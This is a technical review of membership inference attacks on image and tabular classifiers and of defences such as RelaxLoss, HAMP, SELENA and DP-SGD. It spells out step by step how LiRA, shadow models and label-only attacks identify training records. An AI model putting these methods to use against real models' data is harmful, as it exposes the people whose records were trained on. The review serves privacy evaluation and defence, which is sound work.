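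In odd-numbered epochs, RelaxLoss evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes instead. Suppose a 10-class model gives a member a probability of 0.45 for the correct class and 0.55 for one wrong class. The method trains on a soft label that keeps the 0.45 and divides the 0.55 equally among the nine wrong classes, giving each about 0.06. The model can then classify the member correctly without becoming more confident in the correct class. The soft label resembles a smoothed label, but its value for the correct class varies between members.

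The upward steps also spread out the members' losses. The gradient on the correct class's logit is $p_y - 1$, so it is only −0.01 for a member with a confidence of 0.99 but −0.4 for one with a confidence of 0.6. An upward step therefore tends to raise the second member's loss much more. If $\Delta\ell$ is the change in an example's loss $\ell$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell + \Delta\ell) = \mathrm{Var}(\ell) + \mathrm{Var}(\Delta\ell) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, \Delta\ell)$$

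and the variance grows whenever examples with a higher loss also gain more. Label smoothing does the reverse, because it pulls all members towards one loss. RelaxLoss thus targets the mean and the spread of members' losses. Early stopping also keeps training loss from reaching zero, but it does not deliberately widen the spread.

On CIFAR-10, the AUC of a loss-threshold attack fell from 0.84 to 0.67 with a target loss of 0.5, and to 0.57 with a target of 1.0. Dodd and colleagues later used the same method on a different network, VGG-16, where a target of 1.0 reduced their measure of the distance between members' and non-members' losses from 0.87 to 0.14.

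Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who trained their shadow models with RelaxLoss. The table gives the accuracy of the strongest attack at the most protective target loss that did not reduce the model's accuracy. The last column is the accuracy of the correctness attack, calculated from the accuracy gap.

| Dataset and network | Undefended | RelaxLoss, unadapted attack | RelaxLoss, adapted attack | RelaxLoss, correctness attack |
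|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 87.3% | 50.0% | 56.0% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 80.7% | 50.0% | 68.2% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 92.6% | 50.0% | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 | 97.5% | 50.0% | 84.2% | 79.2% |

The 50.0% figures are misleading. The unadapted attackers did no better than guessing only because their cut-offs came from models with much lower losses. On the ResNet-20 networks, RelaxLoss removed almost all the leakage beyond the accuracy gap. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-11, it left the accuracy gap at 58 points, so even the crudest attack succeeded.

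### Penalising the distance between distributions

A developer can also measure the output gap during training and penalise it. Li, Li and Ribeiro do this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance they used to compare softmax outputs. At each step, the method takes a batch of members and a batch of validation examples from the same class, and adds the distance between their outputs to the loss. With a similarity function $k$ that is 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, the squared distance is

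$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(\text{members, members}) + \bar{k}(\text{validation, validation}) - 2\,\bar{k}(\text{members, validation})$$

where $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity over all pairs. To apply this to the thought experiment, take two members at 0.8 and two validation examples at 0.6 and 1.0, and compare only that one score. If $k = e^{-d^2/0.08}$ for a difference of $d$, the three averages are 1, 0.57 and 0.61, so the squared distance is about 0.35. Comparing the means would have given 0. The penalty therefore responds to a narrow band of members that matches the non-members' average.

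Training uses only the part of the penalty's gradient that comes from members, because the model would otherwise start to fit the validation examples and stop treating them like new data. Attacks on the validation examples did about as well as guessing, with advantages below 0.02.

The MMD penalty resembles a confidence penalty, but it pulls outputs towards those on the validation examples instead of towards a uniform distribution. Used alone, it tended to lower test accuracy as well as training accuracy, so Li, Li and Ribeiro combined it with mix-up, which trains the model on blends of two images and their labels. The blended labels are soft targets, as in label smoothing, but their proportions vary at random.

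In the following results, test accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. The original figures for advantage are attack accuracy minus one half, so the table shows them doubled.

| Dataset | Advantage without defence | Advantage with defence | Accuracy gap without defence | Accuracy gap with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mean of five networks | 0.32 | 0.15 | 21.5 points | 9.8 points |
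| CIFAR-100, mean of five networks | 0.64 | 0.27 | 61.9 points | 23.1 points |
| Texas100 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 28.0 points | 13.9 points |
| Purchase100, penalty without mix-up | 0.28 | 0.18 | 19.1 points | 15.2 points |

The undefended networks already used weight decay and dropout, so these gains are in addition to those from standard regularisation. But the method needs a validation set as large as the training set, and the comparison leaves out what the developer could have gained by training on the validation examples as well. In the same experiments, tripling the training set from 10,000 to 30,000 images cut the best attack's advantage on an undefended CIFAR-100 network from 0.63 to 0.39.

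### The most exposed examples

The evaluations of RelaxLoss and the MMD penalty report how well attacks do on average, and HAMP's evaluation reports the share of all members an attacker can confidently identify. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argue that neither measures how safe a particular person's record is. Their example is a program that only announces whether one chosen record was in the training set. On a dataset of 50,000 records, an attack on this program can have a true positive rate at most 0.002 percentage points above its false positive rate, so the program passes the usual tests even though it completely exposes that person.

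Real networks also expose some training images more than others. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 networks to measure LiRA's success on each image separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time, but only about 4% of members overall. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

Few developers can train 20,000 networks, so Aerni and colleagues designed a test that needs only 64. They gave 500 training images, called canaries, random wrong labels, included each canary in the training data of half the networks, and counted the attack's successes only on the canaries. A network can give a canary's wrong label high confidence only by memorising it, so each canary stands in for the worst case in a real dataset.

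They also chose an attack to suit each defence. For HAMP, they ignored the scores, queried the model with 18 shifted or flipped versions of each image, and recorded which ones it classified as the given label. A simple classifier trained on shadow models then predicted membership from the 18 results. This works because HAMP's query-time step never changes the predicted class. For RelaxLoss, ordinary LiRA was enough.

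The baseline was DP-SGD with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless, with an $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}$ above 3,000 in the medium-accuracy version and above 100 million in the high-accuracy one. It was tuned for accuracy with recent improvements to the algorithm.

| CIFAR-10 defence | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR, LiRA on ordinary images | TPR at 0.1% FPR, adapted attack on canaries |
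|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

HAMP and RelaxLoss look as private as high-accuracy DP-SGD on ordinary images, but they leak far more about the canaries and are less accurate. RelaxLoss controls the mean loss of a batch, so a network can still memorise a few unusual members. Spreading out members' losses does not protect those members either, because LiRA compares each one's loss with the loss expected for that example. DP-SGD caps every example's gradient at each step, which may explain why it protects canaries even with very little noise.

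HAMP's query-time step hid some membership information. Without it, LiRA identified more than twice as many canaries as the label-only attack did against the full defence. The remaining protection may shrink under a stronger label-only attack, since Aerni and colleagues used a simple one that needs little compute.

SELENA comes closest to the ideal target. It trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to match, for each member, the outputs of only those models that did not train on that member. A mislabelled image can still leak through a near-duplicate, because models that trained on the image may give the near-duplicate the same wrong label, which the final model then learns. The attack's true positive rate was 13.8% for mislabelled images alone and 52.7% when each had a near-duplicate that was itself a member half the time.

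Aerni and colleagues did not test the MMD penalty. It probably shares RelaxLoss's weakness, because one mislabelled member only slightly changes the distance between two batches.

The ranking in the table is less certain than the leakage. All the experiments used CIFAR-10, and HAMP and RelaxLoss were trained without data augmentation while the DP-SGD baseline relied on it, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy. On Purchase100, Chen and Pattabiraman had tested standard DP-SGD with a loose guarantee ($\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}$ of 62.5). It came close to HAMP's protection against their attacks but lost 13.6 points of accuracy.

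### Replies and later defences

Earlier papers had mostly reported that purpose-built defences beat DP-SGD. Chen and colleagues found that RelaxLoss had about 16% higher relative accuracy than DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at similar levels of privacy, and *MIST* (2023) cites several such comparisons. None of the five defences that Aerni and colleagues re-tested had previously been compared with a DP-SGD model with more than 80% test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

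Their test is now more widely used. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) adopts their networks and mislabelled canaries, and uses RelaxLoss as its example of a defence without a guarantee. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) proposes a newer defence that adds noise to a finished model's outputs, in amounts that depend on how sensitive each query is, and compares it with HAMP, RelaxLoss and SELENA. This defence does not retrain the model, so it cannot remove what the model has memorised. HAMP's results suggest testing such a method against attackers who use only the predicted class.

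Jebreel and Sánchez found LiRA much weaker against well-regularised networks. When the attacker had to set cut-offs on shadow models and members were rare among the candidates, a much smaller share of the examples LiRA flagged were members. The set of members it flagged at very low false positive rates also changed considerably between training runs, although its overall ranking of examples remained informative. These findings concern ordinary training images, so they do not contradict the canary results. The undefended network in Aerni and colleagues' experiments was trained with weight decay and random flips and shifts, and LiRA still identified every canary.

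## Attacks that do not rely on a single confidence threshold

A developer who reports that a defence defeats membership inference may be making any of four claims, which the table lists from weakest to strongest. For example, RelaxLoss reduced one set of attacks to random guessing, but LiRA still identified 74% of the mislabelled canaries in networks trained with it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What may still work |
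|---|---|---|
| One threshold attack fails | That attack, run with a cut-off suited to the defended model | A two-sided rule, or a classifier trained on whole output vectors |
| Every attack that applies one rule to the outputs fails | A small total variation distance or, since nobody can compute that for a large network, the failure of several attacks adapted to the defence | An attacker who knows what to expect for each example |
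| Attacks calibrated to each example fail | Many shadow models trained with and without each example, and a low TPR at low FPR, including on unusual examples | An attack that uses other information, such as the weights |
| No attack can exceed a stated limit | A proof about the training procedure | Attacks that stay within the limit |

Calibrating to each example can beat the best single rule by a wide margin, as in the earlier case of the easy and hard photographs. Suppose an attack uses the score $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the true-class confidence, and non-members' scores are spread evenly from −2 to 8 because some examples are easier than others. If training on an example raises its score by 0.5, members' scores are spread evenly from −1.5 to 8.5. The best single rule labels only examples scoring above 8 as members and has an advantage of 0.05. An attacker who can predict each example's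 score to within 0.1, both with and without training on it, classifies almost every example correctly.

### How LiRA works

LiRA gets those predictions from shadow models:

1. The attacker gathers data similar to the target's training data and trains many shadow models, each on a random half of it. Every example, including the one in question, is then a member of about half of the models.
2. The attacker queries each shadow model with the example and converts the true-class confidence into the score $\phi = \ln(p/(1-p))$. Confidences pile up just below 1, and this conversion spreads them into a roughly bell-shaped distribution.
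3. The attacker fits one Gaussian curve to the scores from models that trained on the example and another to the scores from models that did not. This requires two means and two variances.
4. The attacker queries the target model with the example and computes its score $\phi_{\text{obs}}$. The likelihood ratio is the height of the "in" curve at that score divided by the height of the "out" curve:

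$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

5. The attacker calls the example a member if $\Lambda$ exceeds a cut-off chosen for the false positive rate that the attacker will accept.

In the following invented cases, the target gives three photographs the same score of 5.5, a confidence of 0.996.

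| Photograph | Scores if trained on it (mean, standard deviation) | Scores if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6, 1 | 5.5, 1 | 0.88 |
| Unusual | 6, 1 | 3, 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Mislabelled | 6, 1 | 0, 1 | 3.3 million |

A confidence threshold would treat all three photographs the same. LiRA gives slight evidence that the easy photograph is not a member and near-certainty that the mislabelled one is. If the curves are accurate, a cut-off of 1,000 on the likelihood ratio keeps the false positive rate below 0.1%, because any score that passes it is at least 1,000 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. The unusual photograph's ratio is far below that cut-off.

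Carlini and colleagues justify LiRA with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which states that among all tests with a given false positive rate, the one that thresholds the likelihood ratio catches the most members. That ratio compares the probability of obtaining the whole trained model with and without the example in the training set, which nobody can compute. LiRA uses a single score instead, so it is the best test only for that score, and only if the Gaussian curves fit. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) notes that the original attack uses only the true-class confidence. An attacker could apply the same idea to the whole output vector, which matters for label smoothing because smoothing also changes the probabilities of the wrong classes.

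LiRA requires a lot of computation. Jebreel and Sánchez needed about 29 hours on one consumer graphics card to train 256 shadow models on CIFAR-10, against seven minutes for a single model. An offline variant uses only models that did not train on the example and estimates how often they would score at least as high as the target. For the unusual photograph, they would do so about 5% of the time, which is weak evidence of membership. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) found that its attack, which needs less computation, beat LiRA on CIFAR-10 with 16 or fewer auxiliary models, while LiRA was better at low false positive rates with more than 32. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* presents a likelihood-ratio attack that works with as few as one reference model. Jebreel and Sánchez cite comparisons in which LiRA still performs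 best when the attacker has more than 128 reference models.

### Combined regularisation against LiRA

Jebreel and Sánchez tested whether well-tuned ordinary regularisation weakens this stronger attack. Their baseline for CIFAR images already used the same crops, flips, Cutout and weight decay as the single-technique tests described earlier. The combined recipe for these images replaced Cutout with rotation, colour changes and CutMix, added dropout at a rate of 0.1 and doubled the weight decay. For the Purchase-100 shopping records, it used dropout at 0.5 and the same doubled weight decay. A third version fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, using strong regularisation. They trained 256 models for each setting and attacked each one in turn, using the rest as shadow models.

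| Dataset and training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | LiRA, AUC | Global threshold, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.27% | 76.5% | 0.10% |
| CIFAR-10, combined | 94.1% | 1.88 | 2.72% | 65.8% | 0.11% |
| CIFAR-10, combined and pretrained | 97.0% | 1.36 | 0.52% | 56.6% | 0.11% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.79% | 88.3% | 0.10% |
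| CIFAR-100, combined | 68.2% | 1.50 | 3.10% | 75.3% | 0.16% |
| CIFAR-100, combined and pretrained | 83.6% | 1.84 | 2.37% | 67.8% | 0.16% |
| Purchase-100, baseline | 94.9% | 1.70 | 4.49% | 70.2% | 0.10% |
| Purchase-100, combined | 93.2% | 1.22 | 0.83% | 62.6% | 0.10% |

The combined recipe cut LiRA's true positive rate by a factor of about four to five, and on CIFAR-10 it also made the network slightly more accurate. The attack still caught 27 times as many CIFAR-10 members as guessing would at the same false positive rate. LiRA worked best on the baseline with a separate variance for each example, but on the regularised network it worked better with a single variance for all examples, catching 3.48% of members. Because an attacker can choose the better version for each network, the fairer comparison on CIFAR-10 is a fall in true positive rate from 10.27% to 3.48%.

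The last column shows why the failure of one threshold is weak evidence of privacy. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the global threshold did no better than chance on the CIFAR-10 baseline, before the extra regularisation, while LiRA identified one member in ten. A developer who used only the global threshold and this measure would have concluded that the baseline was private. The global threshold's AUC on the same network was 60%, which is better than chance. Carlini and colleagues found the same contrast between average and low-FPR results for the loss threshold.

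Pretraining gave the largest reductions and the best accuracy. However, these experiments measure membership only in the fine-tuning set, so they do not show what the network reveals about the images used for pretraining.

### The loss ratio as a warning sign

Across 41 configurations, Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA succeeded more often as the loss ratio rose, and that networks with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable. They recommend the ratio as an indicator because a developer can compute it without running an attack. It is better for comparing networks trained on the same dataset than networks trained on different ones. The Purchase-100 baseline had a ratio of 1.70 but leaked more than the regularised CIFAR-10 network, which had a ratio of 1.88. The CIFAR-100 baseline leaked more than the CIFAR-10 baseline, although its ratio was one seventh as large.

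The 22 configurations compared earlier, on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, broadly follow the same trend. With only crops and flips, the loss ratio was 714 and LiRA identified 8.47% of members. The most protective setting that still produced a usable network combined heavy augmentation, dropout of 0.25 and weight decay of 0.005. Its loss ratio was 1.18 and LiRA identified 0.33% of members, but accuracy fell to 86.7%.

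None of the 22 configurations or the combined recipe included label smoothing. CutMix trains on soft labels, but their proportions vary from image to image, so members do not all have the same target.

The loss ratio could also mislead a developer who uses smoothing. In the invented pair of networks used earlier to explain how smoothing exposes members, the one-hot network has a mean loss of 0.026 on members and 0.367 on non-members, a ratio of about 14. The smoothed network has losses of 0.115 and 0.265, a ratio of 2.3, yet the best single-rule attack's advantage rises from 0.40 to 0.65. Smoothing keeps members' loss from approaching zero, which shrinks the ratio whether or not non-members reach the same target.

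### Accusations when members are rare

Most evaluations use equal numbers of members and non-members, and set the cut-off on the target model's own scores, which a real attacker does not have. Jebreel and Sánchez instead took the median of the cut-offs that worked on the other 255 models. They then computed precision for different shares $\pi$ of members among the candidates:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

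The table gives the average results on CIFAR-10, with LiRA estimating a separate variance for each example.

| Training | FPR aimed for | FPR achieved | Precision, 50% members | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1% | 0.10% | 99.0% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
| Combined | 0.1% | 0.19% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| Combined and pretrained | 0.1% | 0.11% | 83.8% | 37.3% | 5.2% |
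| Baseline | 0.001% | 0.002% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Combined | 0.001% | 0.033% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Combined and pretrained | 0.001% | 0.017% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

Suppose an attacker has 100,000 candidates, of whom 1,000 are members. Against the baseline at an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA correctly identifies about 102 members and wrongly flags about 100 non-members. Regularisation lowers precision because the attack catches fewer members and the borrowed cut-off fits the target less well. Against the combined recipe, an attacker who aimed for an FPR of 0.001% got an average FPR 33 times as high, mostly because of a few models with very high rates.

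Jebreel and Sánchez conclude that individual accusations become weak evidence, so people can plausibly deny membership. But with a precision of 21.6%, the attack still raised the probability of membership from 1% to more than one in five. An attacker who used a single variance for all examples did better at the strictest setting, reaching a precision of 80.1% when 1% of candidates were members.

Members need not be rare among the people an attacker tests. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, by Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, describes an attacker who can query models from two medical studies of different conditions and knows that someone took part in one of them. The attacker starts with a 50% probability that the person was in a given study, and the attack's precision on the regularised network is at least 95%.

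### Attackers who see only the predicted class

Some defences change the reported probabilities without changing the predicted class, which Choquette-Choo and colleagues call confidence masking. Their main example is MemGuard, which adds noise to each output vector so that a membership classifier trained by the developer misclassifies it, while the vector still sums to 1 and the predicted class stays the same.

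An attacker can ignore the probabilities and look only at the predicted class. The simplest version is the correctness attack, whose advantage equals the accuracy gap. To do better, the attacker has to query altered copies of the example, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested three ways of doing so:

- **Shifted or rotated copies.** The attacker records which copies the model classifies correctly and passes the pattern to a small classifier trained on a shadow model.
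- **Distance to the decision boundary.** The attacker searches for the smallest change that makes the model predict another class. A larger distance suggests a member. A good estimate took about 2,500 queries, which cost about $0.25 per example at the prices of the time.
- **Random noise.** The attacker adds noise to the example many times and counts how often the prediction survives. This also works on records that nobody can rotate or shift.

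An attacker who sees only the predicted label can use an input's distance to the decision boundary in place of its confidence. In a linear classifier with two classes, this distance is the size of the input's logit divided by the length of the weight vector, so ranking inputs by distance gives the same order as ranking them by confidence. With weights (3, 4), whose length is 5, an input with a logit of 2 lies 0.4 from the boundary and has a confidence of 0.88. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected the two rankings to agree roughly in deep networks too. On CIFAR-100, the distance attack was right 88.0% of the time, against 88.1% for an attack with the full output vector and 83.5% for the correctness attack.

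The next table shows attack accuracy with and without MemGuard, where random guessing would be 50% accurate. Adult is a set of census records. MemGuard never changes the predicted class, so the correctness and noise attacks are equally accurate with and without it.

| Dataset | Output-vector attack, no defence | Output-vector attack, MemGuard | Correctness attack | Noise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
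| Texas100 | 84.0% | 50.0% | 73.9% | 80.3% |
| Purchase100 | 86.1% | 50.0% | 67.1% | 87.4% |
| Location30 | 92.6% | 50.0% | 72.1% | 89.2% |
| Adult | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% | 58.7% |

The 50.0% figures are suspicious because the output vector includes the predicted class, so an attacker who sees the vector can always use the correctness attack. A tested attack that scores lower than the correctness attack was badly adapted, as happened with RelaxLoss in the previous section. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend the correctness attack as a routine check for confidence masking.

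Li and Zhang (2021), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, independently reached similar results. One of their attacks needs no altered copies of the example. The attacker uses the target model to label a separate dataset, trains a local model on those labels, and computes the candidate's loss on the local model. Members and non-members of the target's training set had different losses, even though the local model was trained on neither. On one CIFAR-10 model, the attack had an AUC of 94%, against 81.5% for the correctness attack. Their attacks worked against most defences, except regularisation heavy enough to damage accuracy.

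Choquette-Choo and colleagues then tested regularisation on networks trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. Most methods left even the correctness attack at 60% accuracy or more, which means an accuracy gap of at least 20 points. Only differential privacy and L2 regularisation with a strength of at least 1 reduced leakage consistently, and both did so by making the model underfit. (They write the L2 penalty as λ times the length of the weight vector, so this strength is not comparable with the values of λ quoted earlier.)

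Strong L2 regularisation resisted label-only attacks because it changes what the model learns. Confidence masking leaves the decision boundary unchanged, with unusual members well inside their own class, and label-only queries can find that boundary. A penalty strong enough to stop the model from fitting those members moves the boundary, so a member's prediction is about as likely to be wrong, or to change under noise, as a non-member's. With a weaker penalty, the network still fits its members and the attack still works.

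Data augmentation can weaken some membership inference attacks while strengthening others. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained on shifted copies of each image, test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7% and the accuracy gap narrowed. The output-vector and distance attacks became weaker, but the attack based on shifted copies became stronger because the network had also learned the shifted copies of its members. It beat what the output-vector attack had achieved on the network trained without augmentation. Training on every shift in every epoch exaggerates the effect, but the attack also matched or beat the output-vector attack on a network trained with a standard random pipeline. The LiRA tests by Jebreel and Sánchez partly cover this risk because they used 18 flipped and shifted versions of each image as queries.

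### Distance to a confident prediction

The distance-to-confident metric of Kaya and colleagues, which found differences under very heavy label smoothing after their attack classifier had failed, measures how much an image must change before the network becomes confident in its correct class:

1. Compute the network's median loss on its training images. Any image with a lower loss lies in a "confident region".
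2. Take an image outside such a region and use the network's gradients to change its pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Repeat, up to 100 times, until the loss falls below the median. Record the largest change to any pixel.
4. Average the distances separately for training and test images. The distance gap is the difference between the two averages as a share of the test average.

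In an overfitted network, training images tend to lie close to confident regions even when they are outside them. The table compares the distance gap with the advantage of the loss threshold attack. Each method uses the settings that weaken that attack the most while keeping the drop in accuracy below 15%.

| Dataset | Method | Threshold attack's advantage | Distance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | None | 0.10 | 46% |
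| | Random cropping | 0.00 | 5% |
| | Gaussian noise | 0.01 | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.36 | 55% |
| | Random cropping | 0.02 | 4% |
| | Spatial dropout | 0.03 | 11% |
| | Distillation | 0.05 | 22% |
| | Weight decay, λ = 0.1 | 0.07 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 0.69 | 86% |
| | Random cropping | 0.09 | 19% |
| | Distillation | 0.22 | 64% |
| | Label smoothing, ε = 0.95 | 0.44 | 86% |
| | Weight decay, λ = 0.0005 | 0.56 | 86% |

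Some differences between training and test images remained after the attacks failed. On CIFAR-10, distillation reduced the attack classifier to guessing and the threshold attack to 0.05, but training images still needed 22% smaller changes than test images. Kaya and colleagues suspect that Gaussian noise hides the confident regions without preventing overfitting, so attacks that use only the original image miss them. Random cropping did well on both measures.

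On CIFAR-100, label smoothing cut the threshold attack's advantage by more than a third but left the distance gap at the undefended level. This is consistent with the attack classifier becoming stronger on the same networks. Weight decay of 0.0005 also left the gap unchanged.

The metric is not an attack, since it compares two averages and an attacker cannot tell from a gap which images are members. It also uses the network's weights and gradients. The smallest gaps, such as the 5% on Fashion-MNIST, may be of no use. Kaya and colleagues suggest that known methods for altering inputs without access to the weights could turn the metric into an attack. The label-only distance attack is related, but it measures how far an image is from losing its predicted class rather than how far it is from a confident prediction.

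### Members that stay exposed

Even the best regularised networks in these experiments leaked some membership information, and some members were more exposed than others. Khalil and colleagues examined this in their most accurate CIFAR-10 network, which used weight decay and dropout and reached 91.8% test accuracy. They selected the members that a loss threshold identified at a 1% false positive rate and mapped the network's features with t-SNE, which places similar examples close together. The selected images lay mostly at the edges of their class clusters.

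They also used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. In typical images the highlighted pixels belonged to the object, but in the exposed images they were often incidental details, such as a red net in front of a cat, the rear light of a car or the people riding on a truck. The network had learned details specific to those photographs, much as the face-recognition network described earlier relied on a pink background.

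This evidence is suggestive but limited, because it comes from one network and a few images, and a loss threshold is a poor way to find the most exposed members. Carlini and colleagues found that on their CIFAR-10 network such a threshold did no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%. The images it selects may not be the ones LiRA would identify.

In experiments by Aerni and colleagues, the images that LiRA identified most reliably were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual. Choquette-Choo and colleagues defined outliers as examples with fewer than 10 close neighbours in a shadow model's features, and aimed their attacks at the most isolated 2%. Targeting these examples raised precision against every defence except strong L2 regularisation and differential privacy.

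Being an outlier raises an image's risk but does not determine whether an attack will flag it. Jebreel and Sánchez trained the CIFAR-10 models 12 times with the same settings but different random seeds. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. Its ranking of images was more stable. About two thirds of the 1% of images ranked most vulnerable in one run were also in the top 1% in another. If a model reveals someone's photograph, it doesn't help them that another training run would have hidden it. But the instability makes it hard for a developer to use a single run to find the people at risk and protect only them.

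Khalil and colleagues suggest removing the exposed examples and retraining, or using machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular examples. They do not settle whether removing some examples creates new risks.

### What differential privacy adds

Every result so far comes from a particular attack, so a better attack could overturn it. Differential privacy gives a limit that holds for all attacks. Let $S$ in the definition be the set of trained models for which an attacker would call a given example a member. The probability of landing in $S$ is the attack's true positive rate on that example if the example was in the training data, and its false positive rate if it was not. The definition then says

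$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

The limit covers threshold attacks, LiRA, label-only attacks and attackers who have the weights. It also applies to each example separately, so it protects an outlier as much as a typical example. The table shows the highest true positive rate the limit allows at a false positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring δ.

| $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}$ | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR |
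|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2.38 | 1.1% |
| 4.95 | 14% |
| 8 | No useful limit |

Khalil and colleagues used $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}$ values of 2.38 on Purchase100 and 4.95 on CIFAR-10. At 4.95, the guarantee alone would allow an attack to identify 14% of members, more than the 10.3% that LiRA identified on Jebreel and Sánchez's CIFAR-10 baseline. At 2.38, the limit is lower than the share LiRA identified on any of Jebreel and Sánchez's regularised CIFAR networks without pretraining. The guarantee weakens when one person contributes several examples. Applying the definition twice shows that two photographs of the same person double the effective $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}$.

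The inequality also gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}$ from a measured attack. If an attack has a true positive rate of 10.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the training procedure cannot satisfy any $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}$ below about 4.6, again ignoring δ. A developer can therefore use a strong attack to rule out a claimed guarantee, but a failed attack does not establish one.

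Researchers disagree about how much the guarantee of differential privacy matters in practice. Jebreel and Sánchez think differential privacy may be unnecessary when a model generalises well enough to suppress the leakage that attacks can measure. They list exceptions, including scarce or unbalanced data and attackers who can see the model's internals. Kaya and colleagues see more value in the strict settings. On Fashion-MNIST, the threshold attack was already close to guessing for $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}$ between about 200 and 2, but a large distance gap remained. The gap shrank only as $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}$ fell from 2 to 0.15, a range in which the attack's success hardly changed.

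Accuracy remains the main obstacle to using DP-SGD. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues tuned it to match the test accuracy of undefended networks, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}$ rose above 100, which guarantees almost no privacy. Starting differentially private training from a pretrained network gave the best balance of privacy and accuracy among all the defences they tried.
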